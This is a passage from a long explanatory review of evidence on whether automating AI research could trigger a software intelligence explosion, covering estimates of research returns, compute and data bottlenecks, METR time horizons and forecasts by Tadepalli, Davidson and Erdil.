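| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1–4 |

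Ho and Whitfill also estimated a range of 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning. Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges extend well below it. The lowest estimate is for chess engines, which have the best record of results. Their published ratings show how they improved over time, while the estimates for other fields rely on a single average growth rate. Chess may be a poor guide to language models, but its low estimate is a reason not to treat the higher ones as typical.

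### Problems with the data

Estimates of how fast efficiency grows differ widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for pairs of models in which the later one matches the earlier one with less training compute. The savings it finds range from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, but the paper calls this method quite unreliable. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho also guesses tenfold a year and gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

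That range is wide enough to support almost any view of takeoff. If research staff grow at the rate Tadepalli uses, r is 0.8 when efficiency doubles each year, 2.7 when it grows tenfold and 4.5 when it grows 50-fold. Tadepalli finds that the rate of efficiency progress accounts for more of the uncertainty about an intelligence explosion than all the other inputs combined.

Research effort is also hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill estimated it from the papers published in each field, but ideas move between fields. For example, the transformer's residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network, owe a great deal to work in computer vision. If effort grew more slowly in neighbouring fields than in the field being counted, total effort grew more slowly too, and the true r is higher than the estimate. Counting company staff instead leaves out academic research and, as Cunningham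 and colleagues point out, includes employees who aren't researchers.

These errors could go in either direction. The estimates also aren't independent, because Ho co-wrote several of them and many rely on the same few measurements of efficiency.

### Allowing for compute

Ho and Whitfill's most important warning was that their main estimates left out compute, which grew along with the number of researchers in the years they studied. If compute were fixed, only part of the past growth in research effort would continue.

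To estimate how large a part, they looked at what companies pay for. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, so compute made up 59% of the total. Counting only research staff, and adding shares given to employees and a broader set of research costs, raised this to about 75%. Ho and Whitfill settled on two-thirds. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, this is also compute's contribution to research. The remaining third is the exponent α on labour in Davidson and Houlden's version of the growth equation, so r falls to a third of its former value:

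- for language models, from 1.89 to 0.63
- for computer vision, from 1.26 to 0.42

Eth and Davidson also adjusted for fixed compute, but they only halved their range. Dividing it by three instead would give 0.3 to 1.3. Chan and colleagues calculate a tenfold acceleration in 17 months using Ho and Whitfill's figures without any such adjustment. Dividing their r of 1.39 by three gives 0.46, and progress then slows after full automation instead of accelerating.

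Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate for language models, using OpenAI's staff and compute instead of published papers. Compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. With compute weighted at two-thirds, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than efficiency, which they put at threefold a year. So r was just below 1 even before they held compute fixed.

The threefold reduction depends on the assumption that a company's spending on labour and compute shows how much each contributes. That assumption could fail if automated researchers became very numerous and learned to manage with fewer experiments. Even so, anyone who quotes an r above 1 as evidence of an explosion should say whether it allows for fixed compute, because allowing for it can reverse the conclusion.

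Ho and Whitfill thought that statistics on past progress had little more to offer, and proposed experiments instead:

- Train old and new algorithms on old and new data, to see how much of the improvement comes from each.
- Give researchers different compute budgets at random and compare how much they discover.
- Test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones.

The second would probably need the cooperation of a company or a large research institute. The third is expensive to do properly because a test at the largest scale takes as much compute as training a leading model.

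### Gains that appear only at large scale

Hans Gundlach, who also led *The Price of Progress*, and a group based at MIT ran the third kind of experiment with small models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023, and the group tried to find out which inventions were responsible.

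Researchers replaced the components of a small modern transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same performance. Most of the changes made less than a twofold difference. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from the transformer itself, suggested that the modern model should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that language models used before transformers. The measured difference was only 7.9 times.

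The missing gains appeared when the group compared the two designs at different sizes. The transformer's advantage was larger for models trained with more compute. At a fairly easy performance target it needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute, and at a harder one about a twenty-ninth. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023 gives this breakdown:

| Source of the gain, 2012–2023 | Gain in training efficiency |
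|---|---|
| Switching from LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold |
| Balancing model size and training data | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

The first two depend on scale and account for 88% of the total gain, measured logarithmically. For a very small training run, the total gain over the whole period may have been only about 20-fold.

This matters for r because a growing compute budget can make an old discovery look like continuing progress. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of increasingly large models that share one modern design. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM grows about 63% a year, because the design's advantage increases with compute, but they are always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. An estimate of r based on the LSTM comparison counts gains from buying more chips as research progress. Those gains stop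 when compute stops growing, however hard researchers work. Chan and colleagues accept that this probably makes existing estimates of r too high for a world with fixed compute.

It is hard to say how much too high the estimate is. Leaving out everything that depends on scale reduces efficiency growth to about 9% a year, which would make r only 0.1 with Tadepalli's figure for research staff. But this leaves out too much, because the transformer was a real discovery. If companies had owned 2023's chips all along, switching to the transformer would have made them hundreds of times more efficient at once, and progress would then have been much slower until the next big discovery. Fixed compute would therefore make progress more uneven, but it would slow average progress only if big discoveries became rarer or brought smaller gains.

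The experiments have serious limits. The largest model had 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation to 2023 spans about five orders of magnitude in compute. Researchers have also spent far more time learning to scale up transformers than LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs could narrow the gap. The study stops in 2023, before reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI adds that models had recently kept improving without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent algorithms can't easily explain that, though better data might.

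### How much comes from better data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that people have credited algorithms with gains that came from better training data. Developers used to train on raw web pages. They now filter the pages, choose the mix of data carefully and add text written by other models, and they pay specialist companies billions of dollars for more data.

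*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026), the source of the comparison Patel later cited, tested this with the first kind of experiment on Ho and Whitfill's list. Patel and Han took one published training recipe and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on the combinations and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. The newest data and recipe together were only about 15 times as efficient as the oldest, although multiplying the separate gains would suggest 44 times.

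If data is the main source of progress, we should expect progress to slow down, because most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, and a selection can only get so much better. AI-generated text might extend the supply, but Patel and Han didn't test it. But Greenblatt pointed out to them that automated researchers would be good at improving data. They could filter the data in many ways, train a small model on each result and keep the best. So they might make rapid progress on data at first, even if the limit isn't far away.

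The effect of data may also be smaller than 12-fold in large models, which matter most. They have more capacity to spare for bad text than small models do, and they can learn from almost anything useful. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach argues that developers also learned to use data better. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text about ten times over, whereas later reproductions of the model were trained mostly on fresh text. Gundlach thinks better text alone explains only a two- to fourfold gain over that period.

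Millidge also sees signs that new algorithms are starting to matter more again, including reinforcement learning for reasoning and new designs from DeepSeek and Google. If he is right, the years before 2025 are a poor guide to r, because the mix of easy and hard improvements has changed.

### A contest to train GPT-2

The NanoGPT speedrun, the contest in which entrants introduced the Muon training method, is a small piece of AI research with a nearly complete public record. Entrants race to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed level of accuracy at predicting text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips.

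According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record time fell from 45 minutes to three by January 2025 and stayed close to three minutes until July. It then began to fall again. Wang (2026) reported in June that AI-driven research by a group called Recursive had cut it from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds.

| Period | Record at the end | Time to halve the record at that pace |
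|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 3 minutes | 2 months |
| January to July 2025 | About 3 minutes | Little or no progress |
| July to October 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 8 months |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | 1 minute 26 seconds | 7 months |
| March to June 2026 | 77 seconds | 20 months |

Entrants made training 15 times faster in the first eight months but only about 2.3 times faster in the next 17 months, which looks like a small-scale version of a fast-then-slow takeoff. Recursive's improvement was 3%, compared with 21% for Muon.

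But the contest exaggerates how quickly discoveries run out. Most of the early records came from applying techniques that researchers had already published elsewhere, so the entrants were catching up with the field. Later records relied more on new inventions, which took longer. The contest also has a fixed goal, whereas a company that runs out of ways to improve a small model can train a different kind of model. Training time can't fall below zero, and steps that take a fixed time, such as loading the data, make up more of the total as the record falls. Nobody can calculate r from the contest, because no record exists of how many hours people spent on it in each period.

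The pause in 2025 is a reason to be careful about declaring the easy improvements exhausted. A commenter on the same post admitted that they had thought the contest was finished after the first 15-fold gain, just before the record fell again. Gundlach thinks training could still become several orders of magnitude more efficient if the rules allowed larger changes to the model's design. He also finds that some of the winning tricks work only for models this small, so further progress in the contest might not help the largest models.

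### New kinds of fruit

People who expect fast progress often reply that new easy improvements keep replacing the ones that run out. A reader of Epoch AI's newsletter listed several times in the past five years when progress seemed about to slow but a new approach kept it going. Developers moved from pretraining on web text to learning from human feedback, then to reinforcement learning in specially built environments, and then to longer reasoning, and each approach brought new easy improvements.

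The same reader still expects no software intelligence explosion. Most researchers, the reader says, think that pretraining on public data reached severely diminishing returns years ago, and many of the newer approaches are heading the same way. The reader expects that by the time AI can do all the research, companies will have spent tens of billions of dollars on these newer approaches too, so automated researchers will have only the remaining improvements to find. This objection is better than pointing to the limits of any single method, because it allows for new methods and concerns how many will be left once research is automated.

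*From AGI to ASI* (2026) is more optimistic. It accepts that AI research probably gets harder, but suggests that this may slow progress only slightly, since hundreds of thousands or millions of artificial researchers would surely have some effect. That many researchers probably would cause a large initial jump in the pace of research, but the new pace might not last, because a larger workforce also uses up the remaining discoveries sooner.

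Whether new approaches can sustain the pace depends on how their benefits grow compared with their costs. Suppose that each new approach makes software K times as efficient, and that finding and developing it takes m times as much research as the last one did. Over many such steps,

r = ln(K) / ln(m)

If each new approach brings a tenfold gain and takes five times as much work as the last, r is about 1.4. If it takes 20 times as much work, r is about 0.8. Progress will therefore slow down if the work grows more than tenfold each time, even if each new approach is as valuable as the one before.

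Nobody has good estimates of K and m for whole approaches, because there have been so few of them. Gundlach and colleagues found only two large scale-dependent changes between 2012 and 2023, and one of those corrected a mistake. If progress depends mainly on rare discoveries like the transformer, even an accurate average of past growth is little help in predicting how soon the next one will come. Automated researchers could find several in a year, or spend that year improving the transformer a few percent at a time.

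## Whether AI must become both cheaper and more capable

Most estimates of r describe AI software with a single number, so a cheaper AI researcher counts the same as a better one. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, objects that this implies enough weak researchers could match any strong one. If that were true, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

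Tadepalli therefore splits progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of work a unit of inference compute does on those tasks. In this model, a software intelligence explosion happens only if both improve fast enough, and rapid progress on one can't make up for slow progress on the other.

### Two limits on research

Suppose a developer has a human staff of L researchers, and enough inference compute to do the work of X more. AI can do a share f of the tasks, while people can do all of them. Tadepalli shows that total research output R, measured in human researchers, can't exceed either of two limits:

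R ≤ L / (1 − f)^(1/(1−σ))

R ≤ L + X

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily extra work on one research task makes up for a shortage of work on another. If σ is 0, research needs every task in fixed proportions. If it is between 0 and 1, extra work on some tasks helps but can't fully replace the others. Tadepalli uses 0.61, which comes from an Epoch AI model of how automation affects the economy.

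The first limit applies even if AI labour is free and unlimited. When AI can do half the tasks, the staff can concentrate on the other half, so each of those tasks gets twice as much human attention. The abundant work on automated tasks also partly makes up for what people still can't get done. Together these raise research output by a factor of at most

1 / 0.5^(1/0.39) ≈ 5.9

When AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370. The second limit is the total supply of labour. If costly inference keeps AI labour to nine times the human staff, research output can't rise more than tenfold, however many tasks AI can do.

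Between these limits, output is

R = [f^(1/σ) · X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − f)^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

as long as f is no more than X/(L + X). Beyond that point the AI labour is spread so thinly that people go back to helping with the automated tasks, and output is just L + X. The table shows research output as a multiple of what the staff would produce alone.

| Tasks AI can do | AI labour equal to the staff | 9 times the staff | 99 times the staff | Unlimited |
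|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4.2 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 2 | 10 | 68 | 370 |
| 99% | 2 | 10 | 100 | 134,000 |

With half the tasks automated, increasing AI labour from nine times the human staff to an unlimited amount raises output by less than 50%. With AI labour equal to the human staff, automating more than half the tasks adds no further output, which is the situation the slow-takeoff view describes. If running costs were 10,000 times today's, OpenAI could run about 2,000 automated researchers, which would at most double the output of a human staff of that size.

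The figures in the last column, unlike the second limit, depend heavily on σ, and Tadepalli acknowledges that nobody has estimated σ for AI research. If σ is 0, the limits for 50% and 90% automation fall to 2 and 10, the same as under Amdahl's law. If it is 0.83, the top of Tadepalli's range, they rise to 59 and more than 700,000. If researchers duplicate one another's work, progress speeds up by less than research output does. With a λ of 0.7, the limits of 5.9 and 370 on research output become speedups in progress of about 3.5 and 62.

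### Why neither is enough alone

If AI improves only in efficiency, AI labour becomes plentiful but the set of tasks it can do hardly grows. The remaining human tasks then account for a growing share of the real cost of research, until they determine how fast research proceeds. Economists call this the Baumol effect.

If only capability improves, the developer spreads the same AI labour over more tasks. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because they add automated researchers. Without efficiency gains, the research workforce stays the same size while ideas get harder to find, so progress slows.

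This gives two versions of r. One, the efficiency returns, is the usual r applied to inference efficiency. The other, the capability returns, is the number of times the first limit doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress keeps accelerating in the long run only if both are above 1, and the lower one determines how strongly.

Chan and colleagues similarly conclude that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion is possible even though some tasks always remain for people.

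### Using time horizons to measure capability

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so nobody can directly count the share that AI can do. Tadepalli estimates how fast that share grows from METR's time horizons, in four steps:

1. Rank research tasks by how long they take a skilled person.
2. Assume that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer.
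3. Count the automated share as the share of human working hours in tasks shorter than the horizon.
4. Use the lengths of METR's own test tasks to estimate how working hours are spread between short and long tasks.

Above four hours, Tadepalli fits a curve on which the share of work left to people is proportional to

(time horizon)^(−k)

with k at 1.31. Each doubling of the time horizon then automates about 60% of the work that remained.

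METR (2026) found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or about sevenfold a year. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to more training compute, which wouldn't continue in a software intelligence explosion. Writing each yearly growth factor as a natural logarithm, and dividing by the growth of research staff, gives

capability returns = (1.31 × 0.458 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

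where 0.39 is 1 − σ. Each doubling of cumulative research effort therefore raises the first limit about 11-fold. Tadepalli's estimate of the efficiency returns is much lower, at 1.07.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, each drawing the six inputs at random from plausible ranges.

| | Central estimate | 95% range | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
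| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Returns were lower for efficiency than for capability in 80% of the simulations.

The 49% is the share of simulations that produced an intelligence explosion when inputs were drawn from ranges Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. It assumes the model is correct, and Tadepalli points out that it is not the probability of an explosion. Other reasonable choices would change it. For example, using only the price data for efficiency would raise the central efficiency returns to 1.36 and the share of simulations that meet the efficiency condition from 56% to about 74%. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced an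 explosion, while 85% of the fastest fifth did.

The finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck is more robust, because it depends on which returns are lower, not on whether either exceeds 1. But the central estimate exaggerates the gap between the two returns. The median capability returns in the simulations were only 2.01, because the ranges for k and σ extend much further below their central values than above them.

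Tadepalli suggests that governments wanting to prevent an explosion could focus on slowing efficiency gains, because at the central estimate, cutting the efficiency returns by about 6% would bring them down to 1. At the top of the range, the cut would have to be about 60%.

### A burst when one condition fails

Tadepalli defines an explosion by what happens in the long run, so the other 51% of simulations include some in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows. This can happen when the weaker kind of progress doesn't limit research at first.

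In this illustrative case, efficiency returns are 0.8, so there is no explosion. AI can do half the tasks at the start, and the share left to people falls by two-thirds each time efficiency doubles. With λ at 1, β at 1.25 and σ at 0.61, capability returns are 3.25, close to Tadepalli's central estimate. The last two columns show the pace of progress compared with its starting level.

| Efficiency doublings | Tasks left to people | Pace if AI labour starts at 9 times the staff | Pace if it starts at 99 times the staff |
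|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 17% | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 6% | 1.5 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 2% | 1.3 | 9.7 |
| 4 | 0.6% | 1.1 | 8.8 |
| 5 | 0.2% | 0.9 | 7.6 |

At first, the tasks left to humans hold research back, but automation quickly removes that constraint. Once AI can do nearly everything, further progress depends on the supply of AI labour, which grows too slowly to keep up with the rising difficulty of research. The burst is much bigger in the last column because the developer starts with a lot of AI labour and too few tasks to use it on. The pace takes 17 doublings to fall back to where it began, compared with five in the other case.

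As in the simpler growth equation, expensive inference makes the burst smaller.

A burst can also happen when efficiency improves quickly but capability doesn't. Progress then accelerates while AI labour is scarce and slows once the human tasks become the bottleneck. Tadepalli doesn't report how many of the simulations include either kind of temporary acceleration.

### How well time horizons stand in for automation

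The assumption that AI can do all tasks up to some length is too simple. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success falls gradually as tasks get longer, rather than dropping from nearly 100% to nearly zero at a certain length. It also varies with the kind of work. Between August and October, agents succeeded on 69% of communication tasks but only 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

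Taken literally, the fitted curve also gives implausible levels of automation. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours. On METR's tasks, that corresponds to AI doing about 82% of the work, far more than it was doing in real research at the time. METR's uncertainty range for the model ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*), so the automated share could be anywhere from 45% to 98%.

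This matters less than it seems to, because the capability returns depend on how fast the time horizon grows, not on how long it is. With Tadepalli's other central values, the returns fall to 1 only if the horizon takes about 15 months to double. OpenAI's figures suggest that it grows faster than that on real work. In March, agents succeeded on 23% of tasks of two to four hours, and in October they did better than that on tasks of four to eight hours. If the tasks were comparable, the time horizon more than doubled in seven months, which would make the capability returns at least 2.1.

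Progress looks slower when the work has to be reliable. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Projections from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than those projections implied. Tadepalli relies on an earlier finding, based on METR's test tasks, that the time horizons for 50% and 80% success grow equally fast. A developer may care more about the 80% figure, since mistakes in research can have serious consequences.

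The data on long tasks are also limited. METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Tadepalli left out tasks with estimated times, so k depends on 15 tasks longer than four hours. If the curve is fitted to all measured tasks longer than one hour, k falls to 0.52 and the capability returns fall to about 1.4. If σ is also 0, the returns fall to about 0.5.

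Even on software tasks, doubling the time horizon doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

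GPT-4's time horizon was under four minutes, so some of the growth since 2023 came from this easy stretch. But the trend continued beyond it, with METR's estimates rising from 60 minutes for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, more than two doublings in under a year.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty well across METR's software tasks as a whole, but earlier studies had found that it does so poorly for video understanding and a broad range of other economically useful work. How well it predicts difficulty in AI research depends on how much of that research resembles software tasks with clear answers.

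METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports how newer models did on them. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If research contains many tasks like these, much of the human bottleneck could remain even if models' time horizon on programming tasks grows.

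### What the model leaves out

The biggest omission from Tadepalli's model is compute for experiments. The model includes only the inference compute that runs automated researchers, so it can't show whether they would have enough compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli partly allows for this in the simulations by letting research inputs grow faster than staff. With Ho and Whitfill's growth rate for research effort, which counts experiment compute, the efficiency returns fall from 1.07 to 0.8.

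The data also come from different periods. The figures for research staff growth are mostly from late 2022 onwards, the price data run from April 2024 to November 2025, and some of the training estimates go back to 2012. None of these sources fully covers the recent acceleration at Anthropic. METR found that benchmark scores there had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

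Newer data wouldn't necessarily raise the estimated returns. Tadepalli assumes that AI supplied only a small part of research labour in the years measured. If AI now supplies much more, research effort has grown faster than staff numbers suggest, and progress would also have to be faster to keep the estimate the same.

Capability in the model covers only tasks that people can already do. If AI became better than any human at choosing research directions, Tadepalli would count this as an efficiency gain on that task. This repeats the original problem with quantity and quality on a smaller scale, because it implies that enough ordinary judgements about what to study next would equal one brilliant one. The forecasts behind *AI 2027* rely heavily on superhuman research judgement, and the model can't properly test that part of their argument.

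In the model, people always do some of the tasks, whereas Eth and Davidson start from full automation. Tadepalli says full automation would need a different model. But if AI could do every task, the first limit would disappear and only the supply of AI labour would matter. If the capability condition is counted as met in every simulation, the share of simulations with an explosion rises only from 49% to 56%, because efficiency still has to improve fast enough.

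## Whether experiments, data and training time set the pace

A new training method can look promising in theory and still fail, so researchers have to test it. Testing takes chips, and the supply of chips by definition doesn't grow during a software intelligence explosion. Sceptics therefore doubt that millions of automated researchers would achieve much more than thousands of human ones. Once the researchers have made their experiments as efficient as they can, they can't test most of their remaining ideas without more chips. Because ideas get harder to find, each improvement takes more experiments than the last, and progress slows.

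### One stock of chips for thinking and testing

Automated researchers also use up some of the compute that their experiments need. Suppose a developer spends a share s of its compute on running them and the rest on experiments, and that research output is proportional to

s^α · (1 − s)^(1−α)

where α is the weight on labour. Output is highest when s equals α. Ho and Whitfill's spending figures put α at about one-third, so the developer should run AI researchers on a third of its chips. If it doubled their share to two-thirds, it would have twice the labour but half the experiments, and research output would fall by about 21%.

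Under the same formula, if each AI researcher costs ten times as much to run, the developer has a tenth of the labour, but research output falls only by a factor of 10^(1/3) ≈ 2.2. If each costs a tenth as much, output rises by the same factor. The price of AI labour has less effect on output when research depends more on experiments.

The formula sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at exactly 1, so enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of experiments. If the elasticity is lower, extra labour can raise output only up to a limit.

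### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity. They first worked out what an explosion would require at each value:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for a software intelligence explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r multiplied by the weight on labour is above 1 |
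| Below 1 | Each improvement makes the next one easier to find |

They consider the last condition implausible, because if it held, human researchers could set off an explosion without any help from AI.

Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by buying much more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu therefore fitted the line

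ln(research compute per employee) = σ · ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

whose slope, σ, is the elasticity. They got 2.58, which means that companies used about 2.6% more compute per employee when wages rose 1% relative to the price of compute. On this estimate, labour and compute replace each other readily.

The second version assumes that experiments have to grow with the leading models. It measures research compute by how many near-frontier experiments (those close in size to the largest training runs) that compute can run. Although compute got cheaper, training runs grew so much that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the economic model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers achieves nothing unless the number of experiments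 also rises.

Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. Adding training compute to the regression cut the slope from 2.58 to about zero, which is evidence against the first version, because the slope shouldn't have changed if that version were correct. But the second version has weaker data. The companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. In effect, the second regression only tests whether staff numbers moved with relative prices after allowing for training compute, so it provides little evidence about experiments.

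Both estimates also use just 27 observations, and their headcounts include people who aren't researchers. The paper shows how much depends on the elasticity, but it barely narrows down the value.

### How high the ceiling might be

Others have borrowed the elasticity from other industries. Davidson examines this approach in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Set today's labour L and compute K both to 1, and let w be the weight on compute. The pace of software progress, relative to today's, is then

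[w · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − w) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

If compute stays fixed and σ is below 1, unlimited labour can raise the pace to at most

(1/w)^(σ/(1−σ))

Epoch AI cited an estimated elasticity of 0.7 for American manufacturing and argued that a value this low would end a software intelligence explosion before efficiency improved tenfold. Davidson reconstructs the argument with w set to one-half, which gives a maximum of about six times today's pace.

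Greenblatt objects that this kind of calculation assumes that labour and compute are in balance today. The table shows how much that matters.

| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum pace if the weight on compute is 1/3 | If it is 1/2 | If it is 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3 times today's | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.71 | 16 times | 6 times | 2.8 times |
| 0.83 | 243 times | 32 times | 8 times |
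| 0.87 | 1,500 times | 100 times | 15 times |
| 0.91 | 59,000 times | 1,000 times | 58 times |

If companies have plenty of chips and too few good researchers, the weight on compute is low and the ceiling is far higher than Epoch AI's argument suggests. But Ho and Whitfill's figures give a weight of two-thirds, which makes the ceiling lower. Whitfill and Wu's method needs a similar assumption, that each company always chose the cheapest mix of staff and compute. A company that couldn't hire or buy chips fast enough would violate that assumption.

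A ceiling on research output would produce a fast-then-slow takeoff, because extra AI labour would soon stop helping while ideas kept getting harder to find. Once extra labour stops helping, each twofold improvement in software halves the pace of progress if λ and β are both 1. If the ceiling is six times the old research output, progress is back to its old pace by the time software has improved sixfold, which fits Epoch AI's claim. If the ceiling is 32 times the old output, returning to the old pace takes at most a 32-fold improvement.

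### Davidson's replies

Davidson thinks estimates from other industries overstate the bottleneck. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas automation would multiply research labour by thousands. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if everyone in a company were as good as its best researcher.

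Another reply is that bottlenecks weaken with time. Estimated elasticities tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms reorganise their work to suit the inputs they have. This can take a factory years or decades, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might do it in days or weeks.

Davidson also thinks the implied ceilings on the speedup are too low. Unlimited superhuman researchers could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the process. He finds it implausible that this would make progress less than 10 times faster, and doubts that the limit is even as low as 30 times. This is an informed guess, and he says a sceptic could reasonably reject it.

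The most direct reply to Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so the supply of experiments isn't fixed. A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments matter, and that their number doesn't rise. Davidson points out that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the supply of AI chips. Yet algorithmic progress doesn't seem to have slowed.

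This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero, at which extra staff couldn't have made up for the lost experiments. It is weaker evidence that compute doesn't matter. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the measured progress came from using old discoveries in larger training runs, which could hide a slowdown in new ones.

Davidson's suggestion that researchers could extrapolate from small experiments has a similar weakness, because the transformer's advantage is small at low compute. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode with Davidson and James Tillman, gives another example, mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the model.

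Davidson concludes that the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. In that range, compute makes little difference while labour is 10 to 1,000 times what humans supply, but a large difference at 100,000 times. Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts with a 900-fold increase in labour. With equal weights, this makes progress 30 times faster if the elasticity is 1, 10 times faster if it is 0.83, and nearly 5 times faster if it is 0.71. The initial jump would therefore be substantial even with manufacturing's elasticity, and would disappear only if the elasticity were close to zero.

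Despite the possible bottleneck, Davidson gave a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, defined as at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year on the same hardware. Effective training compute counts a more efficient algorithm as if it were extra chips.

### Erdil's slower forecast

Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In the November 2026 debate that Patel hosted, Erdil said the main disagreement with Kokotajlo was whether software could improve this much by itself, with a fixed pool of compute and a roughly fixed amount of data apart from what AI generates. The feedback loop would have to continue through many powers of ten of improvement to bring something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence doesn't justify much confidence in this, and gives it a 10–20% chance within three years.

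Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. He expects progress to accelerate so much after that that weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data will soon disappear.

Erdil mainly argues that the case for an explosion is unproven, so his position doesn't depend on a particular estimate of the elasticity. He is also closer to Davidson than their reputations suggest. His 10–20% lies inside Davidson's range, although the two define the event differently. Erdil doesn't expect AI progress to be slow by ordinary standards either. He predicts that within a year AI will be able to beat any video game sold on the large online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

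Erdil's median date for full automation, 2040, is earlier than the timeline in a previous Dwarkesh Podcast interview, whose first chapter was titled "AGI will take another 3 decades".

### Running out of human data

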